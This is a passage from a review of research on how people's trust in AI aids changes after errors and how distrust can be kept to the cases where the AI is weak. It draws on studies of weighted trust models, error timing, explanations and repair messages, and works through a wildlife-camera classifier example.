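The outcome people see also seems to affect their trust. Trust fell by 5.0 points when people followed a wrong suggestion and got the answer wrong, but by 3.7 when they ignored it and got the answer right, even though the aid had made the same mistake both times. However, people are more likely to follow a suggestion when they already trust the aid, and then they have more trust to lose. A wrong suggestion also seemed to reduce trust slightly more when the person's own first choice had been right (5.0 points versus 4.2), but this difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.07).

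### A rule with separate weights for failures and successes

To find out whether people give failures extra weight, researchers need a rule that separates weight from surprise. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, propose one in which a person keeps a running total of good experience, α, and another of bad experience, β:

trust = α ÷ (α + β)

Each success adds w_s to α, and each failure adds w_f to β. If the two weights are equal, the person counts successes and failures equally. If w_f is larger, failures count for more than their number justifies.

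Suppose the ranger starts with α at 80 and β at 20, so trust is 80%. The table shows how trust changes after one failure and a run of successes, first with both weights at 20 and then with the failure weight raised to 50. Guo and Yang use the weights 20 and 50 in an illustration.

| | Failures and successes weigh the same | Failures weigh 2.5 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 80% |
| After one failure | 67% | 53% |
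| After one success | 71% | 59% |
| After four successes | 80% | 70% |
| After ten successes | 88% | 80% |

With equal weights, trust recovers after four successes, which is how many an 80% accurate classifier produces for each failure. With the heavier failure weight, recovery takes ten successes, and on average more failures will have occurred by then. Trust therefore drifts down. If the classifier is right with probability r, trust eventually settles at

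r × w_s ÷ (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

With equal weights, this equals r. With weights of 20 and 50, trust in an 80% accurate classifier settles at about 62%, which is below the ranger's own 70%. A ranger who keeps one trust score for all photographs would therefore stop using the classifier completely.

But if the ranger keeps separate scores, trust settles at 78% by day and 21% at night, and the ranger rightly keeps using the classifier by day. In this example, giving failures extra weight causes a general loss of reliance only if the ranger combines day and night into one score. Guo and Yang's model assumes that combination, since it has a single trust value for the whole system. It can describe how much an error lowers trust, but it can't explain why people fail to keep separate scores.

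Guo and Yang fitted the rule to 39 people who supervised four simulated drones for 100 rounds. It predicted their trust ratings better than two earlier models did, and in general the failure weight was larger than the success weight. A later study suggests that this is far from universal. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, fitted the same rule to 130 people working with a threat detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time, and sorted them into three groups:

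| Group | People | Average weight of a success | Average weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers, whose trust followed the rule closely | 91 | 2.21 | 1.88 |
| Disbelievers, whose trust stayed low | 25 | 0.43 | 6.48 |
| Oscillators, whose trust swung widely | 14 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Everyone | 130 | 1.64 | 2.57 |

Failures weighed about 1.6 times as much as successes on average, but slightly less in the largest group. The 25 disbelievers account for the overall difference. A modest average bias can therefore come from a minority who react very strongly to failures, while the majority hardly overreact.

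The disbelievers may have started with little trust rather than lost it. Their fitted starting values imply an initial trust of about 18%, compared with 64% for the Bayesian decision makers. They also had lower expectations of automated systems before the experiment. They checked the detector's result themselves in 78% of rounds, compared with 51% in the largest group. This did not make them significantly better at finding threats, and they did worse at the tracking task they had to perform at the same time.

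### When the error comes and how serious it is

In Guo and Yang's rule, the order of events doesn't affect a person's final trust, so thirteen successes and one failure give the same result wherever the failure comes. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of record in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. They had 364 people watch an AI classify 14 images, either to spot military threats or to find social media pictures unsuitable for children. For most participants, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point. Other people had judged beforehand whether the mistake was serious or minor. The remaining participants saw no mistake.

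Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.03 in the serious-error conditions and 3.27 in the minor-error conditions. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came last. When a minor error came last, it was 3.35, so lateness alone did not obviously lower trust. When Freel and colleagues excluded the participants who saw no errors, severity and timing still had significant effects, but the evidence that a late error is especially harmful when serious was weaker (p = 0.08).

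Some participants said the seriousness of the mistake outweighed the AI's good record. One said it had made only one mistake, but "it was a really big one." This judgment may be reasonable rather than biased, since people have good reason to demand higher accuracy when errors can do serious harm. A single trust rating can't show whether people thought further errors were more likely or only more harmful.

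The late error may have done more damage because it was fresh in people's minds, or because too few correct answers followed to offset it. Participants gave their rating right after the last image, so the effect might have faded within a day. The evidence on order is also mixed. He and colleagues suspected that early mistakes had done particular harm in their fake-review lesson, but found no significant difference between orders.

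Freel and colleagues found significant differences between individual conditions only in the military setting. With about 23 people in each of the 16 conditions, they could easily have missed similar differences on social media. Because they asked only about overall trust, their results can't show whether a late or serious error lowers trust more on other kinds of image too, or only on images like the one the AI got wrong.

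### How to tell the explanations apart

Human projection and salience predict different patterns of spillover:

| | If human projection is the cause | If salience is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on cases that people find easy | Trust falls on harder cases in the same subject | Trust falls widely if the errors are striking |
| Errors on cases that people find hard | Trust hardly falls on easier cases | Trust falls as much as after equally striking easy errors |
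| Errors that are costly or recent | No more spillover than from minor or early errors | More spillover |
| Subjects that seem unrelated | Little spillover | Spillover wherever the person relies on one overall impression |

Existing results don't fit either column neatly. In the irrigation experiment, errors on the hard crop led people to delegate the easy crop less, while errors on the easy crop did not clearly reduce delegation of the hard one. Human projection predicts the reverse. But participants had already seen the AI's record on both crops, so they had less need to infer one from the other. In the betting game, more than half of the fall in bets carried over between mathematics and trivia, which seem unrelated. Striking errors could explain this, since the system had been confident and wrong. People could also have reasonably doubted the confidence score, which was used for both mathematics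 and trivia.

Anthis and colleagues propose an experiment that varies the difficulty of the failed tasks and how noticeable the error pattern is. They expect that hiding the pattern would reduce reliance more than making it unlike a human's. To separate projection from salience, an experiment would also have to vary how striking each error is. For example, the ranger's classifier could fail on elephants in clear view or on half-hidden antelopes. Some errors would only put a photograph in the wrong folder, while others would send out a patrol unnecessarily. Every group would see the same number of errors, except for a control group that would see none.

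The experimenter would then measure how often people used the classifier on other animals, some easier to identify than those it had failed on and some harder. If only the errors on elephants reduced use on harder animals, regardless of the consequences, projection would be the better explanation. If the false patrols reduced use on every animal, regardless of which kind the classifier had mislabeled, salience would be the better explanation. The experimenter should also tell some participants the classifier's true accuracy on the other animals, because people who had been reasonably inferring it from the errors should then stop. Asking about a different classifier would also show whether people had lost trust in this one or in AI generally.

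Judging by the precision of Dreyfuss and Raux's estimates, an experiment would need about 550 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in beliefs between easy and hard failures. Testing whether striking errors change that difference by another 5 points would take about four times as many people.

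## What keeps the loss of trust confined to the failure region?

Experiments have not yet shown that any measure reliably confines the loss of trust to the failure region. Explaining why an AI makes mistakes has the most direct support, because it prevented a general loss of trust in one set of studies. Other measures improved people's decisions or raised their trust, but did not clearly make them use the AI more where it was strong. Raising trust in the AI overall can also bring back overreliance where it is weak.

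### Stating where the AI does well

If a lesson gives only the classifier's accuracy at night, the ranger has to guess its accuracy by day and may guess too low. Also giving a reliable daytime figure removes the need to guess, so bad results at night should no longer lower the ranger's daytime estimate.

The evidence that such figures work is indirect. None of the teaching experiments compared people who learned only about an AI's failures with people who also learned how accurate it was elsewhere. In the drone and irrigation experiments, some distrust spread even among people who had both kinds of information.

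Repeating the AI's accuracy may not be enough, because people in one setting of the irrigation experiment delegated less without clearly changing their estimates of that accuracy. They might have responded better to a comparison between the AI's accuracy and their own, since the choice to delegate depends on both. For the ranger, the comparison would be that the classifier is right on 90% of daylight photographs and rangers working alone are right on 70%.

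People may also believe what they see over what they read. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) cites a study by Yin and colleagues in which the accuracy people observed affected their trust regardless of the accuracy the experimenters had stated. A ranger who reads "90%" and then sees two mistakes in the first five daylight photographs may stop believing the figure, even though a classifier with 90% accuracy will make at least two mistakes in five photographs about 8% of the time. A lesson could prepare the ranger by adding that one daylight answer in ten will be wrong.

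### Giving a reason for the errors

Knowing why an AI makes errors can help people judge what those errors imply about other cases. In the earlier example, the ranger assumed a correlation of 0.5 between daytime and nighttime accuracy, so bad results at night lowered the estimate of daytime accuracy from 80% to 60%. If the ranger learns that darkness causes the errors and now assumes a correlation of 0.1, the estimate should fall only to 76%, and the classifier remains the better choice by day.

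Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, tested how knowing why an automated aid might err affects trust in it. In their studies, university students used an aid to help judge whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err. Knowing the reason increased both their trust in the aid and their reliance on it.

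This finding concerns the aid as a whole and doesn't separate the kinds of slide it handles well from those it handles badly. It is good evidence that a reason can prevent a general loss of trust, but it doesn't show that people who know the reason also avoid the aid where it is likely to be wrong. If the reason makes people rely on the aid more for every slide, they may go from relying on it too little to relying on it too much.

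Which reason users are given for a failure should matter too, although this is an inference. If the classifier fails because of darkness, the ranger has no reason to doubt it at noon, but if it fails because its training photographs were carelessly labeled, the ranger has good reason to doubt it at any hour. A true explanation can therefore justify more distrust outside the failure region as well as less, and a teacher who doesn't know the cause should not make up a reassuring one.

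### Making the AI seem less human

Presenting an AI as less human-like should weaken human projection. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this in their 60-round delegation experiment. The AI was less accurate than people on easy mathematics problems (66% versus 78%) and more accurate on hard ones (66% versus 23%).

The 59 participants described earlier saw an AI named "Morgan", with a human-like logo and example answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Another 58 saw the same AI presented as a "black box", with no name or reference to a human.

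| | Human-like AI | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Final choice: AI for hard problems only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |
| Final choice: AI for both kinds | 34% | 15% |
| Any other final choice | 11% | 12% |
| Easy problems given to the AI during the 60 rounds, out of 30 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Hard problems given to the AI during the 60 rounds, out of 30 | 22.5 | 21.2 |

The black-box version mainly corrected overuse. In the end, 89% of one group and 88% of the other chose the AI for the hard problems, where it was strong (the sum of the first two rows). The improvement came from people who no longer used it for the easy problems, where it was weak.

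During the 60 rounds, the black-box group also gave the AI slightly fewer hard problems. That difference could easily be due to chance, but even one that small can reduce the number of correct answers. Moving 1.3 hard problems from the AI to people loses about 0.6 correct answers, roughly what moving 4.7 easy ones adds.

Any reduction in underuse is therefore inferred, mostly from what people believed. In an earlier sample of about 300 people, Dreyfuss and Raux compared each person's estimates of the AI's accuracy on easy and hard problems. At the start, people who rated the human-like AI 10 points higher on easy problems also rated it about 4.5 points higher on hard ones, compared with 1.5 points for the black box. If people connect the two kinds of problem less closely, a failure on one should do less damage to their trust on the other. But these figures come from comparing different people,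 so they don't show how one person's beliefs change after a failure.

In the earlier sample, the black-box version also made people less likely to use the AI for both kinds of problem, but it did not make them more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux found signs that some participants misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they told the second sample that one set was at grade-school level and the other at high-school level. The rise from 55% to 73% came from this second sample. If their explanation is right, a less human-like AI helps only when people can tell the two kinds of case apart.

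The black-box presentation also lowered trust from the start. Before seeing any results, people expected the black-box AI to solve 63% of the hard problems, compared with 79% for the human-like version. After 60 rounds, the estimates were 65% and 70%, close to the true figure of 66%. But someone who expects little of an AI may stop using it before learning how good it is.

### Giving each part its own identity

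Separate identities should encourage people to judge each part of a system by its own record, but looking different does not seem to be enough. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment by Kluck and colleagues in which distrust spread between four drones even when they differed in color, wing shape and size. Different names and apparent capabilities also had no detectable effect on the fighter pilots' trust.

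Lopez and colleagues varied the number of voices instead, because people can treat several voices from one device as several individuals. In their smart-home experiment, students had either one voice assistant for all four rooms or a separate one for each. The automation worked perfectly for the first 12 trials, but in the living room it was only 60% reliable for the next 48. Students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each stage.

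| | One assistant, before the fault | One assistant, after | Four assistants, before the fault | Four assistants, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the living room's automation | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Average trust in the other three rooms | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Share of trials using automation in the living room | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Average share of trials using it in the other rooms | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

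With one assistant, trust in the three reliable rooms rose after the living room became unreliable, so there was no loss of trust for four identities to prevent. With four identities, trust in the reliable rooms stayed almost unchanged, at a low level for automation that had never failed there.

Lopez and colleagues still interpret the rise as system-wide trust, because ratings of the other rooms changed when one room had a fault. They note that an earlier study by Ross also found that a reliable component seemed more trustworthy beside an unreliable one. Students with one assistant may instead have been learning how reliable the rooms without faults were. Extra practice alone can't explain the difference between the groups, since both had the same number of trials. The experiment gives no reason to prefer separate identities to reduce underreliance, because the effect on use did not differ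 significantly between the groups and the single assistant did better on average.

Students may have found it easy to confine their distrust to the living room because the assistant named that room whenever it reported a failure there. This is a conjecture, because every student who used the automation heard such reports, which left no group without them for comparison. If it is right, a clear "night" label on each error would help the ranger more than a second assistant with its own voice. A second assistant would also falsely suggest that there are two programs.

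### Repairing trust with a message

Pareek and colleagues studied what happens when people can check an AI's answers on some cases but not others. They had 150 people classify shapes and another 150 classify animals. The items included familiar ones, such as rectangles and horses, as well as invented shapes and obscure animals, such as the markhor, a wild goat. Participants saw the AI's answer and said whether they thought it was right, but never learned the correct answers.

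People judged the AI by its answers on familiar items. The odds that they would agree with it on an unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times as high if it had just been right on a familiar one as if it had just been wrong. Someone who would agree half the time after an error would agree about 62% of the time after a correct answer. Pareek and colleagues point out that this habit misleads people when the AI's accuracy differs between the two kinds of item. They suggest letting people work with the AI on familiar cases where it is about as accurate as on the unfamiliar ones, but did not test this.

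The AI was right 80% of the time in the first phase, 20% in the second and 80% again in the third. Average trust on a seven-point scale fell by about 0.7 points in the second phase. Before the third, most participants saw a message meant to restore their trust. The published comparisons imply these differences in final trust from people who saw no message:

| Message from the AI | Shapes | Animals |
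|---|---|---|
| Its underlying model had been updated | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| It was sorry | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| It promised to do better | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| It denied being at fault | −0.2 | −0.3 |

Only the update message clearly worked better than no message, and it raised trust above its level before the errors. Pareek and colleagues suggest that it implied the errors came from a faulty model that someone had now replaced. The denial gave no cause for the errors, and one participant asked who was to blame if not the AI. These results fit the finding that people keep more trust in an aid when they know why it errs.

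It is unclear whether such a message could reduce spillover. In this experiment, the AI's accuracy fell and then recovered on every kind of item, so it had no lasting failure region. The researchers also compared the messages by how much people trusted the AI overall, not by how often they agreed with it on unfamiliar items.

The claimed update coincided with a real improvement. If the ranger's classifier were still right on only 40% of night photographs, the same message would be false and could send the ranger back to using it at night. In the earlier example, spillover left team accuracy at 78.6%. A message that restored reliance both by day and at night would raise it to only 79.0%, whereas restoring daytime reliance alone would raise it to 82.6%.

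### Explaining answers when trust is low

An AI can also respond to low trust by defending its answers. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), people answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses with advice from a simulated AI. On each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the advice, gave a final answer, learned the correct one and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

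Some participants saw a short explanation supporting the AI's answer whenever their last rating was 4 or lower. At these moments, underreliance was 13% to 31% lower than among people who never saw explanations, and final accuracy was 10% to 19% higher. Overreliance did not rise enough to cancel the benefit. Showing explanations all the time worked less well, and made the doctors less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always saw explanations stopped trusting them after seeing many misleading ones. A 10-second message that the AI was thinking did not help, so people seem to have needed the arguments themselves.

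The improvements are probably real, but their size is uncertain. Each group had only 20 or 30 people, and the people who often distrusted the AI contributed most of the low-trust moments. The explanations may also have changed who still had low trust later, which makes the groups harder to compare.

The experiment did not measure spillover, because the AI had no failure region and participants gave it a single trust rating. A single rating would work poorly for the ranger's classifier. The ranger might rate it low only because of its errors on night photographs, and the software would then show explanations supporting its wrong answers on those photographs. Showing supporting explanations only for daylight photographs would be better, but no experiment has tried this. The ranger would also have to keep giving ratings, since Srinivasan and Thomason could not accurately predict low or high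 trust from people's behavior alone.

### When reassurance brings back overreliance

Reassuring people about an AI's strengths can make them trust it more where it is weak. The doctors in the same study accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. A clear lesson doesn't remove this danger. In the experiment with Wikipedia questions, even people who had written accurate rules overused the AI on its weak topics.

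The earlier limit on spillover can be turned around to show when reassurance is worth the risk. It improves accuracy if

rise in reliance inside the region ÷ rise outside it < (1−p)·a ÷ (p·d)

For the ranger, the right-hand side is 0.16 ÷ 0.06, or about 2.7. Below this limit, reassurance does more good than harm, so it helps even if it raises reliance twice as much at night as by day. If night photographs make up only 5% of the total, the limit is nearly 13, and reassurance is unlikely to do net harm. If they make up half, the limit falls to 0.67, and reassurance that raises reliance equally by day and at night does more harm than good. The same is true if they make up 20% but mistakes on them do three times as much harm, which lowers the limit to 0.89.

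One way to limit the danger is to also show people reasons the AI's answer might be wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason also tested these counterarguments, showing them when trust was above 8. Overreliance at those moments was 10% to 23% lower than without them. People who saw supporting explanations at low trust and counterarguments at high trust had the highest final accuracy of any group. For the ranger, this suggests showing supporting explanations by day and counterarguments at night, though that is an inference, because the study chose which to show based on the person's trust, not the kind of case.

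### A lesson about the night photographs

A short lesson for the ranger could combine several of these measures if testers have measured the classifier's accuracy on the ranger's own photographs and confirmed that darkness causes the errors.

> In daylight, this classifier names the right animal in 90 photographs out of 100, while rangers working alone get about 70 right. It's better to use its answer for these photographs, though about one in ten will be wrong. At night, the classifier gets only 40 out of 100 right, while rangers still get about 70, so it's better to identify those animals yourself. The classifier does worse because it can't make out an animal's markings in the dark, a problem that daylight photographs don't have. About 80 of every 100 photographs come from daytime and 20 from night. A label on each photograph shows whether it comes from day, dusk or night, and it's best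 to treat dusk like night.

The ranger would then practice on 25 photographs drawn at random, and see the right answer after each. On average, 20 would be daytime photographs, of which the classifier would get 18 right, and 5 would be night photographs, of which it would get 2 right. A random sample avoids showing failures more often than they occur, and it can persuade a ranger who doubts the stated figures. In the earlier example, the ranger thought there was a 70% chance that the classifier was strong. After a typical sample of 25, Bayes' rule raises that to more than 99%, and the expected daytime accuracy rises from 81% to about 90%.

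No experiment has tested this lesson as a whole. Its parts have different amounts of support:

| Part of the lesson | What experiments found | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at night | Notes about an AI's weak groups restored people's accuracy on similar woodpeckers | That reliance by day stays the same |
| Accuracy by day | Knowing each drone's accuracy improved trust ratings, but some distrust still spread | That adding this figure reduces spillover |
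| The rangers' own accuracy | Not tested separately | That the comparison keeps rangers from overrating themselves by day |
| The share of night photographs | Not tested separately | That it keeps rangers from giving night failures too much weight |
| The reason for the errors | Dzindolet and colleagues found more trust and reliance when people knew why an aid might err | That the increase occurs mainly by day |
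| A classifier without a name or personality | Dreyfuss and Raux found less overuse where the AI was weak | That it also prevents underuse where the AI is strong |
| A label on each photograph | Lopez and colleagues found that use fell only in the room that failure reports named | That the naming was the cause, and that it works for a single classifier |
| Practice on random photographs | Not compared with practice on extra failures | That a typical mix keeps the daytime estimate accurate |
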